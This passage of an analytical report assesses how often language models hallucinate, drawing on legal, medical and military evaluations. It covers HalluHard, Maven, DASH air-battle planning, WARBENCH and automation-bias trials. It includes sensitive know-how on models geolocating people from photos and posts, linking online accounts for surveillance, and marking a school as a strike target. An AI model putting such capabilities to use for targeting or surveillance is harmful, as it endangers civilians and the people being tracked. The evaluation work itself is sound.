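*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the early legal and medical tests on recent models. Its 950 opening questions cover law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Most of the 250 legal questions come from the Stanford test of legal research tools. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one after each of the first two answers. Each question comes with an instruction that the model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims.

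For law, medicine and research papers, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions and checked up to five claims from each answer. A program built around another language model looked up each cited source, read the full text where it could, and checked whether the source existed as cited and supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination. The rates below are the percentages of checked claims that were hallucinations.

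| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search | 36% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33% | 29% |

These rates are very high for models that were among the best available at the end of 2025. They don't show that Claude Opus 4.5 was worse at law than the products in the Stanford test, which hallucinated in 17 to 33% of answers. The Stanford rate is per answer, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per claim. If each of five claims in an answer had an independent 33% chance of being a hallucination, about 86% of answers would contain at least one. The rules were also stricter than Stanford's. A legal claim failed if its citation had a wrong year or page number, or if the source only partly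 supported what the claim said about it. Requiring precise citations gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

The checking program made mistakes too. On a sample of ten answers about research papers, it agreed with human checkers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. If it misjudged 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones, it would report a rate of about 30% when the true rate was 24%. An error of this size would not change the general picture, but small differences between models may mean little.

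Errors became more common as conversations about law, medicine and research went on. Fan and colleagues examined seven models more closely and found that about 4 to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer about a research paper reappeared later. They think the models start to rely on their own earlier mistakes. An analyst who finds an invented report in an answer would probably do better to start a new conversation than to ask for a correction.

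More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law was 46% without reasoning and 26 to 34% with it, though the rate did not fall steadily with more reasoning effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more claims, so a lower rate per claim may not reduce the number of errors in a report.

### The companies' own figures

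OpenAI found far lower error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking than Fan and colleagues did. Aigazine reports that, on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found 0.8% of the model's claims incorrect and at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses. Fan and colleagues found hallucinations in 34% of the model's legal claims and 74% of its medical ones.

The gap probably comes more from the questions and rules than from any dishonesty. Many ordinary ChatGPT users want help with an email or an explanation of something well known, which seldom requires a precise citation. Military use includes both work like this and work that needs precise citations. The 0.8% might be a reasonable guess for an officer's routine correspondence, but not for a question about an obscure weapon that the model has to answer with sources.

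OpenAI's figures also show uneven progress. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. In the later test that Aigazine describes, incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking before falling to 0.8%. MindStudio's *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.6* relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 cut hallucinations by over 50% in medicine, law and finance. A relative reduction doesn't show how many errors remain, because that also depends on the original rate.

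*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of factual knowledge in several languages. The model replied that it was unsure 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time. If the rest of its replies were right, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The digest calls the model well calibrated, and it may be, but a user who looked only at the 12.1% would trust its answers too much.

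Anthropic's later models have not all become more cautious. The company called hallucination "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but in July 2026 it reported a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

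All these companies tested their own products. The results for Claude are also of limited use to US forces, which have stopped using it.

### Whether the order of difficulty has held

If newer models make fewer errors but still err most often on the same tasks, the early studies remain a guide to where errors will occur, though not to how many. The evidence mostly fits this pattern, with some important exceptions.

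Hallucination rates have fallen on at least one fixed set of questions. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the rate in law fell from 53% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 46% for GPT-5.2 in December, and the rate in medicine fell from 93% to 73%. All 15 models that worked without web search hallucinated less on the legal questions than on the medical ones. This difference probably reflects the particular questions rather than anything general about law and medicine, but its consistency shows that the same material can be hard for models of very different quality.

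Models also still make more errors on less common subjects. On HalluLens, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more about less prominent pages, just as models in the early legal study did with less prominent cases. In programming, Fan and colleagues found that all 17 set-ups, including those with web search, made more errors in Elixir than in Python, which is much more widely used.

False premises are one exception to the stable order. GPT-4 usually accepted imaginary dissents in the early legal study, whereas Claude Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80% of the time in Anthropic's test, which uses different questions. Fan and colleagues asked recent models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but little known. The models hallucinated more about the real ones and abstained more often on the invented ones.

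Fan and colleagues suspect that a little familiarity encourages a model to guess. Bang and colleagues found something similar with invented businesses and events. Models most often accepted them as real when they were set in a city or country that books mention moderately often, rather than a very famous or very obscure one. If this pattern is general, it complicates Khlaaf's argument that errors increase as material becomes less familiar. A model might decline to answer questions about a militia that formed last month, but invent details about one that appears in a few old news articles.

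This improvement may not extend to false details in documents. GPT-5 reportedly did worse than GPT-4o when researchers planted a false detail in a patient's file. The researchers did not ask the model whether something existed, and the file appeared to confirm the false detail.

The other exception is web search, which changed the ranking of law and medicine. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in medicine fell from 86% to 29%, slightly below its legal rate of 33%. GPT-5.2 Thinking also improved in medicine, but its legal rate stayed about the same. The difference may be partly because medical guidelines are often free online, while much legal material is in long opinions or behind paywalls. An old ranking of tasks is therefore a fairly good guide for a model working from memory, but a poor one for a model with documents.

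### What documents cure and what they leave

In the best case, supplying documents greatly reduces hallucination. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 45% of the HalluLens questions that it attempted from memory. Bang and colleagues cite another test, on summarising news articles, in which its hallucination rate was 1.5% as of December 2024. The tasks and units differ, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it. News summaries are the best case because each article is short and clear and contains everything the summary needs.

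Search is harder, because the model has to find the right document and then use it correctly. The results for research papers show which step improves. The last column below is the overall hallucination rate that Fan and colleagues report minus the reference failures.

| Model | Web search | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source correctly cited but does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
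| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7% | 23% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but it barely reduced misgrounding for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which still affected nearly half of all claims. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may therefore have seen only a title and a short extract and filled in the details. Opus 4.5 did better, perhaps because it relied more on encyclopedias.

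Some of this misgrounding should disappear once models can read whole files. But the Stanford researchers found that Westlaw's tool often misread court decisions it had retrieved, so access to the text does not always prevent errors.

Even a model that read its documents perfectly would face problems with the documents themselves. Bang and colleagues recommend FaithEval, which tests models on documents that lack the answer, disagree with one another, or contain a statement that contradicts common knowledge. Models often answered confidently when the documents lacked the answer, had particular trouble with subtle disagreements between documents, and tended to fall back on common knowledge when a document contradicted it. The newest models tested were not necessarily more faithful to the documents. FaithEval counts an answer as correct if it follows the document, even when the document is false,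 so a high score would not show that a model can spot a false report.

### The errors that matter in a classified archive

Invented reports are probably the least serious of these problems for an intelligence service that connects a model to its archive. Retrieval prevents them better than it prevents the other errors. They are also the easiest error to catch without retrieval, because every report normally has a number and a simple program can check whether a cited report exists.

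Misgrounding is harder to catch because a reader who receives only the finished assessment may not have clearance to see the original report. Models may also rely on older knowledge over a new report. Suppose dozens of public articles place a brigade at the base where it spent 20 years, and a single classified report then places it somewhere else. A model that relies on what was common in its training data could name the old base while citing the new report.

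Missing information may be the most dangerous problem, because intelligence archives are full of gaps. An analyst may ask where a missile battery is when no source has reported on it for a month, and the right answer is that nobody knows. If Kalai and colleagues are right about grading, models will tend to guess in such cases. A military test of retrieval should therefore include many questions that the archive cannot answer, and count declining to answer them as correct.

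Retrieval may make a false report in the archive more persuasive, because the assessment will cite a real document from the service's own files. A public claim about a new drug can usually be compared with other studies, but an archive may hold only one report on a secret site.

Many military users may not yet be able to retrieve documents from such an archive. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has no unified system that gives frontier models access to the operational data they need. Without that access or a web search, a chatbot has to answer from memory. The early legal tests are therefore still relevant, though a current model would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4 did.

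## What has been measured on intelligence and targeting tasks

Most public tests of AI on military work evaluate programs that recognise objects in images or propose plans. A few evaluate language models on text, measuring whether a model can locate a person, respect the laws of war or answer questions about Army manuals. None measures how often a model invents facts in real intelligence reports.

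### Maven and the human analysts

In the Army's 2024 evaluations, Maven scored 60% and human analysts scored 84% at identifying objects. The 60% is a score for Maven's computer-vision programs, which find and label possible targets in satellite images and drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes these programs from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see the labels. The platform's language models do other work, such as answering questions and looking for patterns across thousands of detections.

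It is also unclear what the 60% measures. If it is the share of real objects that Maven found, the other 40% are misses, and a launcher may go unnoticed. If it is the share of Maven's labels that were right, the other 40% are false alarms, which could put a bus on a target list. The analysts' score is presumably on the same basis, so Maven probably erred about two and a half times as often as they did.

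Maven's success rate drops outside deserts, which its training data emphasised, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI website. This may explain why Khlaaf puts Maven's accuracy as low as 30% in some situations. An officer who relied on the 60% figure in a forest would be trusting the system too much.

Errors in the labels also limit how accurate a language model's summary of them can be. If 60% of the labels are right and a model faithfully summarises ten of them, about four of the ten objects in the summary will be wrong. If the model also garbled 2% of the labels, fixing that fault would raise the share of correct statements only from about 59% to 60%. Human analysts review the labels and should remove some errors, but CSIS gives no figure for how many.

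Maven has probably improved since 2024. CSIS writes that its performance has risen dramatically "by all accounts", but the numbers it cites are for speed and staffing, not accuracy. In one series of exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications in the war with Iran were correct.

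### The Air Force's missile detector

Khlaaf's other example is an Air Force targeting model that was supposedly 90% accurate but proved only 25% accurate in practice. The original report, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep*, December 2021), differs slightly. It quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, and describes an experimental image classifier whose 25% accuracy came from a test rather than combat.

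The program at first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The program reported 90% confidence in its answers, but nobody had measured that figure as an accuracy rate.

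The case is still good evidence that performance may not carry over from one military task to a very similar one. It doesn't show how much accuracy fell, because Simpson gave no figure for the first sensor. It also doesn't show which change caused the fall, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One explains that such data is hard to fix because armed forces may have plenty of images from one viewpoint and very few from any other, and because Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians and streetlights.

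Simpson worried more about the false confidence than the low accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 65 percentage points, compared with 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2 in the early legal study. The systems and methods are too different for a comparison of the gaps to mean much, but in both fields a system's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

### Language models that read images

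Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. In November 2026 Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a study of such models from eight companies. It mainly tests whether the models would refuse to take part in targeting, but some of its results are also relevant to accuracy.

For the drone tests, Vals built a computer model of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, medics and ambulances, and saved images from almost 200 camera positions. The researchers had placed every figure themselves, so they knew the right answers. When asked to mark military targets, the models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers.

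Another test used real satellite images of Minab, where an American strike hit a school next to a military complex. Each model received the same request 32 times. According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's report, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military objective in 22 runs, more often than any other model. OpenAI's models never marked it as one.

All 32 runs concerned the same small area, so the 69% figure shows how consistently Opus 5.5 makes one mistake, not what share of schools it misidentifies. Estimating its general error rate would require many different sites. The researchers also presumably chose this site because a strike had already made it notorious, and ordinary sites may be easier.

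OpenAI's score of zero is hard to interpret too, because a model could avoid marking the school either by recognising it or by declining to mark anything. When the researchers framed the request differently, OpenAI's models selected the school in some runs. This suggests that abstention, and not only better recognition, contributed to the zero. A test of accuracy would need to record abstentions separately, as the better hallucination tests do.

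Vals AI acknowledges that it did not try to measure how accurately models pick targets, whether they follow the laws of war, or how they would perform in the American military's actual procedures. It also had no access to the versions of models that companies adapt for government, and it left out legal review and human oversight.

Anthropic replied that the test assessed image recognition and not competence in real operations, and Vals concedes part of this. Anthropic's spokesperson added that such uses clearly break the company's rules, that it bans users who attempt them and that more safeguards were on the way. Anthropic has also said that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In Maven, separate computer-vision programs label the images, so it is unclear whether military users ever relied on Claude to interpret a satellite photograph. Even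 so, the test is a reason not to let a language model identify buildings unless evidence other than the image confirms what they are.

### Finding people from photographs and posts

Anthropic had published its own tests of intelligence work two months earlier, in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The tests were meant to show how useful models could be to people who misuse them, but the results are also among the few public scores for language models on tasks that intelligence analysts do.

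In one test, models had to say where a photograph was taken, without search tools or location data. The 6,000 photographs came from the image-sharing site Flickr, and their hidden location tags supplied the right answers. Anthropic compared the models' results with published results for players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations from street-level images.

| Model or players | Median error | Within 1 km |
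|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr, Champion Division | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr, Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| GeoGuessr, Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

The best model seems to do better than the best players, although the comparison is loose because the players saw different images and could move around in the scene. Even Mythos Preview was off by more than a kilometre on over three-quarters of the photographs. Whether such a result counts as an error depends on its intended use, since it may be accurate enough to tell an analyst which region to search but is far too inaccurate for choosing a building to strike.

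One mistake resembles an error in the legal tests, where Llama 2 credited too many Supreme Court opinions to Joseph Story, one of the best-known justices. A photograph showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head, and a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington and Opus 5, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

In another test, models had to work out where 1,697 anonymised Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, this time with a search tool. The median error was between 20 and 31 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one of the six models guessed within a kilometre of home. Anthropic judged that 23 of those 135 successes were mostly luck, because a model had named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby. An analyst could not have told such a guess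 from a real inference. A score that counts only correct answers would not reveal this problem, much as a count of invented citations does not reveal misgrounding.

Anthropic also tested whether models could tell which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person. It had a model write the posts for two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, and made 200 tasks from them. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are right) and recall (the share of real links that the model finds):

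F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 16 real links and a model proposes 10, of which 8 are right. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 62%. A model with 50% precision and 80% recall would get the same score, but half the links it proposed would be wrong. For a service that puts people under surveillance or on a target list, the second model is much more dangerous, so the F1 score alone can't show whether a system is fit for that use.

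Mythos Preview did best on this task, taking about 11 minutes to get through material that would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic calls the results only suggestive because the invented posts were repetitive and not fully realistic. The tests also covered only people in large cities, and Anthropic leaves the harder problem of finding someone on a thinly populated battlefield to future research.

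### Plans for an air battle

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with its own personnel in a series of experiments called DASH. The tools propose courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapon to send against a target. They are combined systems, and the Air Force has not said which of them use language models.

In the second experiment, in summer 2025, a tool produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. These figures come from a Space Force general involved in the series, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Henley (2025) claims in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, that there were 30 times more options than from human-only teams, which is hard to reconcile with ten plans against three.

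The general conceded that not all the plans were viable, but he gave no error rate. As an example, he described a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather was cloudy. Despite the article's headline, this is an omission rather than a hallucination in the usual sense. Every statement in the plan could be true, and the plan would still fail because it left out the weather. Doctors who checked GPT-4's clinical notes also found more omissions than false statements.

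The third experiment, in September 2025, gave more impressive results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. People took about 19 minutes, and the tools took less than one minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations".

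Ohlund described several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most were trained in air operations, but some tasks involved ships or electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operations. Proposing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process.

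The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. If the other tools did much worse, a commander who bought one without knowing which was best could expect a rate below 97%. The 48% baseline comes from stressed people doing unfamiliar work, so it probably understates what experienced planners achieve on problems they know. But wars also produce stress and unfamiliar problems, so the figure may be more realistic than one from a test under calm conditions.

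The claim of no hallucinations is weaker than the 97% figure. Henley describes hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", but some of the best tool's failed plans would surely fit that definition, so Ohlund must have meant something narrower, perhaps invented facts. Neither account gives the number of plans or the method used to check them. If the team found no hallucinations in 30 plans, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 plans, the upper limit would be about 1%.

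### Decisions under the laws of war

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 military scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, then asked the models what to do. Some scenarios present legal dilemmas, such as human shields or a military objective beside a protected building.

Each model's compliance score was the share of these dilemmas in which it recommended a lawful action. Another score measured how often it mentioned the legal rules that applied. The two scores can differ because a model might mention that a hospital is protected and then recommend shelling it. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. A separate rubric scored tactical quality on choice of target, use of resources, timing and protection of the model's own forces.

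The right answers are less certain here than in a test of legal citations. Historical records show what a commander did, but not what would have happened if he had acted differently, so experts have to judge tactical quality. Li and colleagues also used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to help resolve conflicts between historical accounts, though human experts reviewed the results.

The best commercial models mostly stayed within the law, while small models designed to run on portable equipment broke it in nearly 70% of dilemmas. The scenarios were chosen to contain dilemmas, so this figure is not the share of all military decisions in which these models would break the law. It also isn't a hallucination rate, because a model can describe a situation perfectly and still recommend something illegal, or recommend a lawful attack based on an invented fact.

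The gap between large and small models matters because the well-known legal and medical tests mostly used large models running in data centres, but troops near the front may have poor connections and need a model that fits on the equipment they carry. Developers often shrink a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, and Li and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they stored each number in four bits. A hallucination rate measured on the full model may therefore not apply to the compressed copy, even if both have the same name.

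Performance also fell badly when the researchers progressively removed from 20% to 80% of the information in the scenarios. But models committed fewer legal violations when they set out their reasoning before giving a recommendation.

Some of the commercial models' advantage could come from having seen the battles in training. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to recall, but they could run their more rigorous check only on open models, because it needs a model's internal probabilities. If a commercial model recognised a disguised battle, its score would overstate how well it would handle a new one.

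### Answers about Army doctrine

The military test most like legal research comes from a contractor. In *HemingwAI*, Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe a program that their employer, ASRC Federal, built to find hallucinations in a language model's answers. The Naval Postgraduate School published the paper in its symposium proceedings, but the company did the evaluation itself.

HemingwAI splits an answer into separate claims and searches reference documents for each one. It marks each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, and links it to the relevant page. Primer's military platform compares claims with sources in a similar way.

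Adams and Banerjee tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 questions and answers, labeled to show which answers contain a hallucination. In random samples of 100, HemingwAI was 11 to 21% better at sorting the answers than Llama 3.2, an older model that anyone can download. This comparison with a weak baseline does not show how many hallucinations HemingwAI misses. HaluBench is also not military material, and because it already includes the hallucinations, the test does not measure how often a model would produce them in military use.

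The company's own military specialists then tried the program on Army manuals of several hundred pages each. The paper reports strong agreement between the program and the specialists but gives no figure. In one example, HemingwAI verified 18 of the 22 claims in an answer and showed a confidence score of 81.8%. That score is the share of claims verified, not the probability that the answer is right. The four unverified claims could all be true but missing from the manuals, and any of the other 18 could be false if the manuals are wrong or the program misread them.

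In a live demonstration, the language model expanded the acronym PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement", and HemingwAI flagged the error and led the user to the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". Ohlund was also concerned about models that don't know military jargon and acronyms. Legal products made a related mistake in the Vals research test when they mistook a finance question for a real estate question.

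A manual is an unusually good reference for this kind of checking because the Army's manual determines what a term such as PIR means in the Army. An informant's report has no such authority, so a program that marked a claim as supported because an informant had made it would confirm only that the report contains the claim.

### How the results compare with law and medicine

The table lists the main tests that produced a number.

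| Test | What it tested | Source of the right answers | Result | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2024 | Image classifier | Army evaluation | 60% of objects correct | 84% |
| Air Force, 2021 | Image classifier | Air Force test | About 25% correct with a new sensor | – |
| Minab images | Language models given images | Known site of the school | School marked in 0 to 22 of 32 runs | – |
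| Locating photographs | Language models given images | Location tags | 10 to 24% within 1 km (Claude models) | Median error 151 km (best players) |
| DASH-3 | Planning tools | Air Force judgment | Best tool: 97% of plans viable | 48% |
| WARBENCH | Language models | Experts in military law | Small models: nearly 70% violations | – |
| HemingwAI | Program that checks language models | Labels in a public benchmark | 11 to 21% better than the baseline | – |

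The military results partly agree with the legal and medical ones. Systems do worse on unfamiliar material, such as a forest for Maven, a new angle for the missile detector or a little-cited case for GPT-4. This supports Khlaaf's general argument, although the clearest military examples come from image classifiers, which learn from different data than language models do. Clean documents also seem to help. The best planning tool worked from a short, carefully prepared set of papers, and medical models make the fewest errors when they summarise a text that contains everything they need.

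The claim that DASH-3 produced no hallucinations fits the medical results less well. Even when GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from complete transcripts, 1.47% of its sentences were hallucinations. At that rate, if errors were independent, about a quarter of plans with 20 statements each would contain at least one. The newer tools may have hallucinated less, but a less thorough check of the plans could also explain the difference, since two doctors checked every sentence of the clinical notes.

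Whether people outperform machines also depends on the test. Analysts beat Maven at identifying objects, while stressed planners did far worse than the best DASH-3 tool. In civilian work, AI products scored slightly higher than lawyers on research questions, and doctors wrote more accurate handoff notes than a model did. A human baseline from one task is therefore no better a guide to another task than a hallucination rate is. The table has no human score for a written intelligence judgment, such as whether a unit is preparing to move.

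The effect of reasoning is similarly mixed. In WARBENCH, reasoning made legal violations less common. In the recent tests of legal questions, it helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Opus 4.5, and law students who used an early reasoning model submitted work with more hallucinations. Reasoning may help models more with recognising that a rule applies than with recalling an exact citation.

A model's ranking on civilian text also does not predict its ranking on military satellite images. With web search, Opus 4.5 had one of the lower hallucination rates on medical questions, but its successor, Opus 5.5, marked the school in Minab more often than any other model.

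Maven's 40% error rate can't be compared with GPT-4's 58% hallucination rate on legal questions, because Maven was labeling objects and GPT-4 was answering questions about court cases. DASH-3 added the time pressure that Shoker and Dorsey find missing from ordinary model tests, but it measured only the quality of the plans, not whether tired staff would notice a bad one.

The military tests also provide little evidence about the errors that persist when civilian models work from documents. HemingwAI checks for misgrounding, but its published results measure how well it detects errors, not how often models make them. WARBENCH includes contradictory reports, which are closer to a false detail in a patient's file, but it scores the decision, not whether the account behind it is true. The legal and medical tests are still more useful than any of these military results for estimating how often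 a model will misread a report or elaborate on a false one.

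## Who catches the error in court, in the clinic and in intelligence reporting

A false statement from a model does harm only if someone acts on it before anyone notices. A commander therefore needs to know both how many errors the model makes and how many get past the people who check its output. Lawyers, doctors and intelligence analysts have very different means of checking, so far more of the same model's errors could go unnoticed in one profession than in another.

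### Who can check, and who wants to

When a lawyer files a brief, opposing counsel reads it for mistakes. She can look up a citation in minutes, and showing that the case does not exist helps her client. The judge's clerk may look it up too. Charlotin's database of about 2,000 decisions is a by-product of such checks. These checks work less well for misgrounding, where the cited case exists but does not support the claim.

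A doctor who signs a model-written note has usually just seen the patient, so she can check the note against her memory and any recording of the visit. But a tired doctor may sign without reading closely, and nobody in a clinic has an opposing lawyer's incentive to expose mistakes. The patient can still object to a wrong detail, and some errors are discovered later when a treatment doesn't work.

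The reader of an intelligence report is in a weaker position to catch an error. *AI and expertise*, Martin's essay on the CIA's website, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses to someone else. A military planner can't go and look at an enemy's missiles, so he relies on people who have photographed them or intercepted messages about them. He may have clearance to read the report but not to see the intercept behind it. No opposing party reads the report. The people it describes don't know that it exists, and an enemy who knows the truth may prefer not to correct a mistake.

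Outsiders rarely catch errors in intelligence reporting. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, concludes that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and that governments exempt these agencies from many of the rules they make for others.

Commanders have one advantage over lawyers and doctors, which is that they can often check a claim by ordering a new observation, such as a drone flight over a bridge. This takes time and equipment, and it does not help with claims about what someone intends to do.

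### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Even when people can check an output, they may not do so carefully. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

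| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They may have noticed more of the errors than this implies, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The AI was imaginary and the researchers set its error rate, so the figures describe how radiologists respond to advice they are told comes from an AI, not how any product performs.

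Other studies suggest better detection. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites one in which a machine wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs. They presumably caught the error in the other three-quarters, perhaps because they had the tracing in front of them and most doctors learn to read one.

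In a recent randomised trial reported by NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They were not told that one group would get suggestions without errors and the other would get suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious ones. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, and those who got the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that length does not remove the problem, and military courses on a new chatbot are probably often shorter.

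The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without a model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports on a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while correct ones improved it greatly.

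The same review reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. This matters a great deal for intelligence work, where many claims are hard to verify. Having the machine explain its output does not reliably fix this, because explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased answers markedly reduced the benefit. If the same is true of intelligence, a model's answers would affect junior analysts more than specialists, whether those answers are good or bad.

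People can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. It also reports that the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have distrusted good answers or asked poor questions, and the scores don't show which. Either way, physicians who had the model's help and gave the final answer themselves scored lower than the model alone.

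### Cadets identifying aircraft

Evidence from national security is scarcer. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

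People who knew least about AI had a 20% probability of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with middling knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake, but many staff who now have a chatbot at work are probably in the middle group.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the first survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the image contained enough information to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

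Those percentages understate how readily both groups followed wrong advice, because they include many trials in which the advice was right. A further analysis used only the trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. The rate was then 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still did much better than the radiologists.

This is encouraging, but identifying an aircraft from three visible features, with only two possible answers, is about as easy to check as anything in military work. The cadets had also given their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a finished assessment has usually formed no view of his own. The comparison also has weaknesses, since the public took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets were students under no threat. Kahn and colleagues accept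 that they can't prove military training made the difference.

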